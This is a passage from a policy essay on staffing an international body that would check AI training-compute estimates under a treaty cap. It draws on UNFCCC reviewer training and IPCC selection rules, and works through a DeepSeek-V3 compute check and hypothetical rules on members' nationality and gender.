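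Even skilled advisers can only make suggestions, which the writers consider and incorporate "where appropriate". That is reasonable for a report that recommends no policy, but governments facing a binding cap would probably want more influence. A compute body could require the writers to answer every comment in writing and let any group of perhaps five advisers order a rerun of the estimate with different assumptions. Advisers still could not change the estimate themselves, so the technical work would stay with the specialists.

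Governments might also object to the host. The British government's AI Security Institute supplies nine of the fourteen people in the second edition's secretariat, Mila supplies the other five, and the British Crown owns the copyright. A Chinese or American company that had to cancel a training run because of such a document would find sympathy at home, even if nobody suspected the staff of bias. A treaty secretariat with staff and money from several countries would be a safer host. The UN panel is closer to this, with funding from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

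Choosing writers for skill is not neutral between countries either, because organisers can choose only people whose work they know. Kwan Yee Ng, the only writer based at a Chinese organisation, works for Concordia AI, which focuses on AI safety and governance. Two Tsinghua University professors are senior advisers, but no one from the Tsinghua and ModelBest team that measured the density of language models is a writer. Under the treaty that MIRI drafted, China could veto a permanent change to the cap. A small technical team with one Chinese member in 33 would give Beijing an obvious reason to use that veto, and would also lack people who know how Chinese developers train their models.

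## Training new reviewers

A national adviser who cannot test an efficiency estimate could learn how. The best evidence on how long this would take comes from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose secretariat has since 2003 trained people to review countries' greenhouse gas inventories (UNFCCC, 2019). An inventory is a country's account of its yearly emissions, most of which officials calculate by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the gas released per unit. Reviewers check that the country followed the agreed methods and that its numbers are consistent, but take no measurements themselves. A compute reviewer would check a developer's figure for a training run in much the same way.

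### From nomination to a review team

Reviewers come from a roster of experts nominated by governments. Experts can fill in the nomination form themselves, but their country's focal point has to approve it. UNFCCC's *Training programmes for expert reviewers* explains that anyone can study the course materials, but only people on the roster can register for the examinations. A capable researcher whose government won't nominate her can therefore complete the course but can't qualify as a reviewer.

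The convention's decisions make training compulsory. Decision 14/CP.20 covers the older training programme, for experts who review the inventories of "Annex I" countries, which are mostly industrialised. The Paris Agreement has since extended reviews to the reports that all countries submit every two years. Decision 18/CMA.1 requires experts to complete training for these newer reviews before they join a team, and decision 5/CMA.3 sets out the training programme.

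Each UNFCCC review team works under two lead reviewers, in practice one from a developed and one from a developing country. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) cites paragraphs 178 and 181 of the annex to decision 18/CMA.1 as the basis for balanced participation between the two groups. A compute body could pair its reviewers in the same way, so that a new reviewer works beside an experienced one and both groups of countries have a part in the result.

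The older review guidelines also barred experts from reviewing a country if they were its nationals or if it had nominated or funded them (UNFCCC, 2020). Under such a rule, Americans could not check American training runs, which are a large share of those that matter, and the US government might refuse to show the records to Chinese reviewers. A compute body would then need qualified people from countries such as Brazil, India or South Korea to carry out these reviews, apart from any political reasons for including them.

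### What the examinations test

The UNFCCC has plenty of nominees. *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2024) counts 2,838 inventory experts on the roster in September 2024, 71% of them from countries outside Annex I. But only 654, or 23%, had passed all the examinations needed to review Annex I inventories under the older programme.

Raut (2024), in *Potential reasons and measures to address the low rate of eligible GHG*, reports that 43 experts enrolled in the last round of that programme's basic course, in 2023, but 10 withdrew and 14 did not turn up. Of the 19 who sat the examination, 13 qualified, eight of them from developing countries. At that rate, a compute body would have to enrol about 33 people to gain ten reviewers.

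Candidates who could pick out a right answer often could not write one. The pass mark was 65%.

| Subject | Average score, multiple choice | Average score, open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | 73% | 40% |
| Agriculture | 58% | 26% |
| Energy | 61% | 50% |
| Industrial processes | 80% | 83% |
| Land use and forestry | 83% | 36% |
| Waste | 83% | 48% |

With only 19 candidates, a few weak scripts could move any of these averages, but the gap is wide in four of the six subjects. Raut, who leads the secretariat's training unit, listed the essay questions among the possible reasons so few people qualified, and the new programme has none. Dropping them should raise the pass rate, but it also removes the part of the examination closest to a reviewer's job of explaining in writing what is wrong with a number.

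The new programme produced reviewers much faster. Its courses are free, online and self-paced, and candidates can sit the examinations several times a year. The figures below come from the UNFCCC's *Training programme of experts for review under the Paris Agreement* (2024) and *Sixth and last progress update on the development of the training programme* (2025).

| Examination | Passed by April 2024 | Passed by May 2025 |
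|---|---|---|
| Overview, for all reviewers | 1,082 | 1,554 |
| Inventories, general | 227 | 611 |
| Inventories, energy | 27 | 190 |
| Inventories, industrial processes | 33 | 144 |

Candidates could first take the inventory examinations in late March 2024, so some of this growth comes from starting at zero. Even so, by May 2025 the programme had 371 newly qualified inventory reviewers, plus 284 experienced ones whom it exempted from the examinations.

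The published pass rate fell from 98.5% in 2023 to 78.8% in 2024 and 76.6% in the first part of 2025. This probably reflects harder subjects rather than weaker candidates, because the only examination offered in 2023 was the overview. UNFCCC also reports that more than 4,200 "experts" registered in 2024. These must be registrations for separate examinations, since only 1,554 people had passed the compulsory overview by May 2025.

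Outside organisations can do some of the teaching. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, a non-profit founded in 2007, claimed in Hanle (2019) that its alumni included over 30% of the experts on the UNFCCC roster. Some were presumably experts before they enrolled, so the figure measures the institute's reach better than its results. A university or a group like Epoch AI could offer a similar course on compute, but a review body that relied on Epoch AI for both data and teaching would have trouble noticing Epoch AI's mistakes.

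### Qualified reviewers who decline

While the new programme was being prepared, lead reviewers concluded that it urgently needed outreach, training and updated approval processes to bring in more experts, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Experts gear up for new wave of climate reports under Paris Agreement*. By April 2024, with the programme running, only 25 people were eligible to review energy and 30 to review industrial processes. A year later there were many more reviewers, but a different shortage had appeared.

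By the end of September 2025 the secretariat had put together 44 teams with 335 places, but it met the rules on composition only "to the extent possible". In UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025), it explains that more and more experts nominated by developed countries were declining because they lacked funding or had too much other work. Places for developed countries can therefore be hard to fill too. Training more people in Africa or Asia would not have helped, since the missing reviewers were already qualified and lived in rich countries.

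In May 2026, lead reviewers again asked governments to pay for their experts and to release them from domestic duties for the whole review, including preparation and writing. They also wanted practical training for new reviewers "to bridge the gap between training and practical aspects of the review process". Experts who have passed the examinations evidently still need help on their first review.

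Money also limits training. The convention's group of experts that helps developing countries prepare their reports could not hold its regular regional workshops in 2025, though partners helped it run smaller ones, according to UNFCCC's *Regional hands-on training workshops of the Consultative Group of Experts* (2025). Reviews have meanwhile fallen behind submissions. Countries had submitted 129 reports by February 2026, according to Jigme (2026) in *Transparency Outlook*, while EnviroNews Nigeria reports that 50 reviews were completed in 2024 and 2025. Delaying a climate report's review by a year does little harm, but a compute estimate that waited that long would describe AI training methods that developers had already replaced.

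The UNFCCC review system has spread expertise well beyond the richest countries. *Second Meeting of Lead Reviewers of Biennial Transparency Reports* (UNFCCC, 2025) lists four participants from Brazil, three from Argentina, and two each from Chile, Cuba and Egypt at the September 2025 meeting. Australia, Canada and China had one each. I think the main reason is that every country has to compile a greenhouse gas inventory. Brazil needs to employ people for this work whether or not they ever review another country's report, so they arrive at the training course with experience. Countries have no similar duty to compile inventories of training compute, and most have no large training runs to report.

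### How much a computer can check

Some inventory checks no longer need an outside expert. In 2025 the UNFCCC secretariat checked 41 countries' inventories itself using a spreadsheet tool built at short notice, and the tool and staff produced 7,712 findings. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) describes the tests. One test flags sudden jumps, defined as yearly changes more than three standard deviations from the average. Another compares two independent calculations of energy emissions, one based on the fuel supplied to the whole country and the other on the fuel burned in each sector, and focuses on differences above 5%.

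Most of the findings were minor, and 42% were changes in the codes that countries enter in place of numbers, such as "NE" for "not estimated". Staff still had to check the quality of the results, and three countries complained that the tool flagged recalculations they had already explained. But 29 countries responded to individual findings, and countries generally found the exercise useful for spotting technical problems. A compute body that automated its routine checks could keep its few specialists for questions that automated checks cannot resolve.

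### Learning inside an assessment

Other bodies train people by letting them take part in the work. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, runs fellowships for early-career scientists, who join one chapter's writing team, work with a mentor and attend the meetings. Fellows see how authors argue about evidence, which no online course can show. An IPBES assessment usually takes several years, but a compute body's fellowship might last only a few months if it were tied to one revision of a cap, so fellows would have to stay for several revisions to learn much.

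The IPCC has chapter scientists, early-career researchers who help the coordinating lead authors with references, figures and consistency checks. This may be the most useful model for a compute body. Somebody has to maintain the list of training runs, rerun the code and record why the panel rejected an estimate, and a person who did this for a year would understand the estimates better than many full members. The IPCC also used its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money to start scholarships for doctoral students from developing countries. The scholarships increase the number of climate researchers, but a student may finish years later and never write for the IPCC.

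A body can also appoint less experienced people as full members and expect them to learn, as the IPCC does when it mixes newcomers with experienced authors. Countries that had gone through an inventory review told the UNFCCC that reviewing strengthened the reviewers' skills and helped them prepare reports at home. This is encouraging, but it comes from satisfied participants, and nobody tested the reviewers before and after the reviews.

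Adding a learner in place of a specialist weakens a small group more than a large one. A review team of eight can still do its work with two learners if the other six know the subject. On a compute panel with only four specialists, giving one of those seats to a learner would remove a quarter of the panel's ability to check an estimate. The learner should join in addition to the four specialists and take a specialist's seat later.

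### What a compute course could teach

Checking a compute estimate from published data is well suited to a course. Take DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A beginner could easily put the model's total of 671 billion parameters into the formula, even though only a fraction of them are used for any one token. This would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the correct figure, and the beginner would wrongly report a breach of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap.

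The student can then check the answer against the hardware, as the UNFCCC's staff do with energy emissions. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on chips rated at roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The first estimate is 35% of that, which is plausible because chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for data. A result of 150% would mean that one of the published figures was wrong. A tolerance of 5% would be far too strict here, but a student can learn what range is believable.

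Someone with a good degree in engineering or statistics could probably learn to do such checks in a few weeks, as could the national advisers in a body modelled on the one behind the *International AI Safety Report*. Once a specialist has shown that leaving out one LLaMA family can change an efficiency estimate, a course can teach everyone to run that test.

Designing an efficiency study is much harder to teach. The researcher has to decide which models to compare, whether to include distilled ones, and whether a pattern found in small models will hold in a training run a million times larger. The textbook answer, where one exists, may be out of date. Researchers mostly learn this by running studies that fail and having colleagues criticise their work. The low marks for open questions in the inventory course suggest that even in a settled field with written rules, many people who know the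 facts struggle to apply them to a new case.

A compute body could certify two kinds of reviewer. The first would check published figures and rerun existing studies, and would need a short course and a supervised review to qualify. The second would design and judge new studies, and would need a record of research. If the balance rule counted the two together, governments could fill the seats it covers with people qualified only for the first role, and the combined total would make the body look more expert than it was.

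### Existing programmes for AI skills and computing

China called for capacity-building at the UN vote in 2026. It had earlier proposed a resolution on the subject, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024. National programmes concentrate on access to chips. In January 2024, the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. Two months later, India approved its IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing for researchers and start-ups and funds training.

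All of these were designed to help more people build and use AI, not to teach them to estimate training compute or algorithmic efficiency. A university with an allocation of chips could still use it for this specialty, and would need only a few chips to begin. Training a model of 800 million parameters, the size of the largest reference model in the Tsinghua team's study, on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 chip at 40% of its rated speed could do that in a little over two days. A group in Nairobi or São Paulo could run a series of small experiments with eight such chips, though, like everyone else, it could not be sure that the results apply to the largest models.

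These programmes lack teachers. There are perhaps a few dozen specialists in the world, and while one spends a term writing a course, they are not producing estimates. Open model comparison of the kind climate modellers have proposed would spread the teaching burden, because a new team could learn by rerunning a published protocol and asking the organisers why its answer differed.

### Whether training can keep up

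The inventory programme supports the complaint that training is slow. Governments asked for it in 2018 and adopted its design in November 2021, and candidates first sat the inventory examinations 28 months later, in late March 2024. If algorithmic efficiency rose 3x a year, it would increase about 13-fold over those 28 months, and a cap lowered to match would fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the first graduate arrived. At 10x a year, efficiency would increase more than 200-fold.

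Studying took up very little of that time, as the 2023 basic course gave students less than ten weeks. The rest went on negotiating, writing and building the website, and a compute body's founders could do most of this before a treaty took effect. A change in the efficiency rate does not make a reviewer's skills obsolete, because dividing chip-hours by a rated speed works the same way at 3x as at 60x. Some knowledge does go out of date, however. A course written before post-training became important would have left out a growing part of the compute, so the material would need revision perhaps once a year, and reviewers would need to take a short new test.

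Research experience takes longer to build. A doctorate takes several years, so no programme that starts after the first cap will produce new designers of efficiency studies in time for the cap's early revisions. The body would have to start with existing specialists, wherever they live, and fill the seats covered by its balance rules with people who can check figures and weigh evidence. If its founders wanted specialists from more countries in the second or third term, they would have to start paying to train them during the first.

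Trained people may also leave their home countries. Many IPCC authors and EU panel members already work abroad, though there is no evidence that training caused them to move. A Kenyan engineer skilled at estimating compute would find most of the jobs in San Francisco, London or Beijing, whereas a Kenyan inventory expert can work for the Kenyan government.

How much this matters depends on the balance rule. If the body counts reviewers by citizenship, the engineer who moves to London can still fill Kenya's seat, and may be better at the work for having moved. If it counts them by workplace, Kenya loses the seat along with the engineer, and the money spent on training her has in effect subsidised the United Kingdom. A body that counts by workplace should therefore pay for jobs as well as courses, such as a half-time post at a university in Nairobi for as long as the holder is a reviewer. Much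 of the work can be done from there because it needs only published data and a laptop, and 27 of the 87 experts at the 2026 inventory reviewers' meeting took part remotely. A treaty could also require every party to report the large computing clusters on its territory, so that even a country with few clusters would need someone at home who could count them.

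## Choosing thirty members: a worked example

How much a balance rule restricts a compute body's choice of members depends on how many specialists there are and where they work, and nobody has good data on either. An invented pool of specialists can still show how the rules work. The pool used here is concentrated in three countries, as the real field reportedly is. Suppose there are 100 specialists in the world and the body has 30 seats.

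| Workplace | Specialists | Of whom women |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 | 9 |
| China | 20 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 3 |
| Twelve other countries | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

Eight of the twelve countries have two specialists each, and the other four have one. We first assume that all 100 specialists are equally skilled and would accept a seat.

### The seats under each rule

A proportional draw gives each group the same share of the seats as it has of the pool. That is 13.5 seats for the United States, 6 for China, 4.5 for the United Kingdom and 6 for everyone else. *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation* (Lang and Skowron, 2015) describes the standard way to handle the half seats. Each group first receives its whole seats, and any seat left over goes to the group with the largest remaining fraction. Here the United States and the United Kingdom tie, so a coin toss decides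 which of them gets the last seat, but the three countries get 24 seats in total either way. Women get a fifth of the 30 seats, or 6.

The IPCC's rule would not change this body if China counts as developing and the selectors had tried to find more women. The six members working in China would meet the minimum for developing countries by themselves, and six women would satisfy the aim of gender balance. The rule would also let the selectors seat all 20 women in the pool. For an even split, they would choose 15 of the 20 women and 15 of the 80 men. Each woman would then be four times as likely as each man to get a seat, though all 30 members would still be specialists.

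A limit of two members per country has a much larger effect if it applies to workplaces. The most specialists it can seat is the sum, over all countries, of two or the number of specialists there, whichever is smaller:

2 (United States) + 2 (China) + 2 (United Kingdom) + 20 (elsewhere) = 26.

The 80 specialists from the three main countries compete for six seats, and the 20 specialists from elsewhere each get one. The last four seats go to non-specialists from countries that have not filled their two places. Up to six women can come from the three main countries and four from elsewhere. If the four non-specialists are also women, the body can have up to 14 women among its thirty members.

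The UN panel applies its limit to nationality instead. Suppose that 18 of the 60 specialists working in the United States and the United Kingdom are citizens of nine further countries, two from each, and that everyone else is a citizen of the country where they work. Four of the 18 are women, three working in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. The limit then allows 6 + 20 + 18 = 44 specialists, more than enough to fill the body. It can include at most 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 women without giving up a specialist. It is reasonable to assume that 30% of the 60 are foreigners, since Tandon found that nearly half of the IPCC's UK-based authors were citizens of other countries.

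A government that cares about where members work might see little improvement. The body could seat all 18 expatriates, two citizens of each of the three main countries and only six people from elsewhere. Then 24 of its 30 members would work in the United States, China or the United Kingdom, the same number as in the proportional draw.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also allow no more than two members from one affiliation. In the invented pool, specialists could still fill every seat under both limits as long as those in the United States and the United Kingdom together worked for at least four employers.

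In a two-tier design, eight specialists chosen for skill prepare the estimates, and 22 members chosen for geographic and gender balance review them. If skill is unrelated to gender or the country where someone works, the eight specialists would include, on average, 6.4 people from the three main countries and 1.6 women. Three or four of the eight would usually come from the United States, so a limit of two per country could apply only to the reviewers.

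If half of the reviewers were women, the body would typically have 12 or 13 women in total. Selectors could meet a gender rule requiring 15 overall by appointing more women as reviewers, so the body would look balanced while men produced nearly all the estimates. Applying the rule to each tier separately would prevent this, but selectors would then have to choose four estimators from 20 women and four from 80 men.

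### Two rules on the same seats

*Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) defines the "price of diversity" as the score of the best possible committee divided by the score of the best committee that obeys the rules. Here, the score is the number of specialists on the committee. In the invented pool, 30 specialists can meet the requirement for 15 women, so the price of that rule is 1. The workplace limit alone reduces the number of specialists to 26, for a price of 30/26, or about 1.15. The two rules together reduce it to 25, for a price of 30/25, or 1.2.

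The body loses the fifth specialist because the workplace limit excludes women as well as men. It admits six of the 16 women specialists who work in the three main countries. Four more are eligible from elsewhere, which makes ten, and four women among the non-specialists bring the total to 14. To include a fifteenth woman, the body has to replace a man from one of the twelve other countries with a woman who is not a specialist. Even with 14 women, the body has no room for any of the 64 men who work in the three main countries.

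Raising the limit to four members per country would remove the conflict. The body could then take 15 women, with four each from the United States and China, three from the United Kingdom and four from elsewhere. Specialists would also fill the other 15 seats.

Bredereck and colleagues warn against taking the word "price" literally, because the score leaves out much of what makes a committee good. A body of 25 specialists whose decisions governments obey would be worth more than a body of 30 whose decisions they ignore.

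Selectors' prejudices can also make separate gender and geography rules work badly together. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) models selectors who undervalue several groups, and assumes that the effects multiply. If selectors mark women down by 20% and people from less familiar countries by 20%, they rate a woman from such a country at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of her true ability. A rule requiring six women and six people from outside the three main countries would do little for her, because the selectors could meet it with six women from the United States and six men from elsewhere.

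In one family of cases, even the best set of separate minimums lost a ninth of the ability that unbiased selectors would have obtained. Minimums for each combination of groups recovered almost all of it, assuming that ability is distributed the same way in every group. In the invented pool, a proportional minimum for women from the twelve other countries would be 1.2 of the 30 seats, which rounds to one. On a body of eight, it would be about a third of a seat, which rounds to zero.

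### If fewer specialists work elsewhere

The result for the workplace limit depends heavily on the number of specialists outside the three main countries, here 20, which a treaty's drafters would know least about. If there are only eight, the limit allows at most 6 + 8 = 14 specialists, and non-specialists hold the majority. The same limit applied by citizenship still allows 6 + 8 + 18 = 32.

| Rule | Most specialists, 20 elsewhere | Most specialists, 8 elsewhere |
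|---|---|---|
| Proportional draw | 30 | 30 |
| IPCC aim, with China as developing | 30 | 30 |
| Two per country, by workplace | 26 | 14 |
| Two per country, by citizenship | 30 | 30 |

Fourteen specialists may be more than enough. If the work needs only eight, none of these rules prevents the body from having them. The workplace limit would prevent it only if fewer than two specialists worked outside the three countries.

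But the limit also affects which specialists the body gets. Suppose the best of the 100 are spread across countries in the same proportions as the rest. Of the top 30, 24 would work in the three main countries. The limit would admit six of those, plus the six from elsewhere, and exclude the other 18. The loss is smaller at the very top. If the best eight included four people in the United States, two in China, one in the United Kingdom and one elsewhere, the limit would exclude two of them. It would exclude more if the best people were concentrated in a few American organisations, which is quite possible. A two-tier design that exempts the estimators would allow all eight to be appointed.

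### Why size matters

A body needs roughly the same number of people to check an estimate whether it has 12 seats or 600. If that number is eight, a body of 12 has four seats left for balance, a body of 30 has 22, and the IPCC, with 664 experts in its seventh assessment, would have 656. Minimum requirements therefore restrict small bodies most. A rule requiring one man and one woman from each of five regions takes up ten seats, which is a third of a body of 30 but less than 2% of the IPCC's total.

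Maximums can be easier to meet in a smaller body. Cutting the invented body from 30 seats to 26 would let specialists fill every seat within the workplace limit. The IPCC has 195 member countries, so a limit of two per country would allow it at most 390 authors, fewer than its 664 experts. But those experts come from 111 countries, and a body of 30 could not match that range under any rule.

Chance also matters more in a small group. If selectors chose eight people at random from the pool, the probability of getting no women would be about 16%. For 30 people it would be about 0.03%. Small groups within large organisations have the same problem. According to climatechange.ie's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*, women were six of the 37 review editors in the physical science group of the IPCC's sixth assessment, a proportion about half their share of the whole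 team.

Several requirements can also clash when there are few seats and few candidates. Lang and Skowron describe a university department choosing a recruiting committee from ten people. For a committee of four, the targets round to two women, two researchers from field A and one each from fields B and C, one junior member and one local member. Both candidates from field C are junior, so the other three members must be senior. All the senior candidates from field A are men, so both members from that field must be men. Adding the man from field C would make three men. The woman from field C is local, and all but one of the senior men from field A are too, so choosing her would bring in a second local member. No committee of four can therefore meet every target, though a committee of three can meet its own rounded targets.

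Having many candidates for each place can make up for a body's small size. The IPCC chose 97 experts for its special report on cities from 1,201 nominations, or about 12 for each place. Of those selected, 53% were women and 54.6% came from developing countries and economies in transition. Both shares are higher than in the seventh assessment's main reports, which have nearly seven times as many experts but only about half as many nominees per place. The invented pool in this example has 3.3 specialists for each seat.

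### Quality, refusals and vetoes

A balance rule could improve a body by offsetting selectors' bias, but this example can't show that because it treats all specialists as equally good. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model selectors who underrate a minority. Both groups have the same distribution of ability, with a few people far better than the rest. If the selectors choose nobody from the minority, the rule makes them replace their lowest-ranked choice with the best minority candidate. This can raise or lower the expected quality of those chosen, depending on how strong the bias is, how large the minority is, how unequal ability is and how many places there are.

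The invented pool has one woman for every four men. Suppose the probability that someone's ability exceeds *t* falls as 1/*t*². With two places, the swap never raises expected quality, because even if the selectors ignored women completely, the best woman would on average only equal the second-best man. With three places, she would replace the third-best man and would on average be a third better. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result that if reserving a place helps with a given number of places, it also helps when there is one more place to fill. The arithmetic is the same for specialists outside the three main countries, who also number 20 against 80. But the model describes a few places and a large field, so it does not apply to 30 places and 100 candidates.

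Specialists may also refuse to serve. Evidence on how refusals affect quotas comes from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a policy question. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that groups agree to take part at very different rates, so organisers have to apply their quotas to a skewed pool. People also drop out after selection. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) finds that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, and that the losses broke quotas. Some organisers choose extra people from groups where they expect dropouts.

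A compute body could not always do that. If half of each group in the invented pool declined, a proportional draw would still have 50 people for 30 seats. Under the workplace limit, the body could easily replace the Americans who declined but not the ten people elsewhere who did, so the number of specialists would fall from 26 to about 16. Under the citizenship limit, it would fall to about 25, because half of the 18 expatriates would also have declined.

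Government vetoes would affect the body differently under each rule. If the United States barred everyone who works there, a proportional body would lose 13 or 14 members, while a body with the workplace limit would lose two. A body that counted by citizenship would lose its two Americans and any expatriates with American employers. A veto over individual names would matter most to small countries. The United States could reject one American and still have more than forty others to propose, but a country with a single specialist would have to accept that person, send someone who cannot check the estimates, or leave its seat empty.
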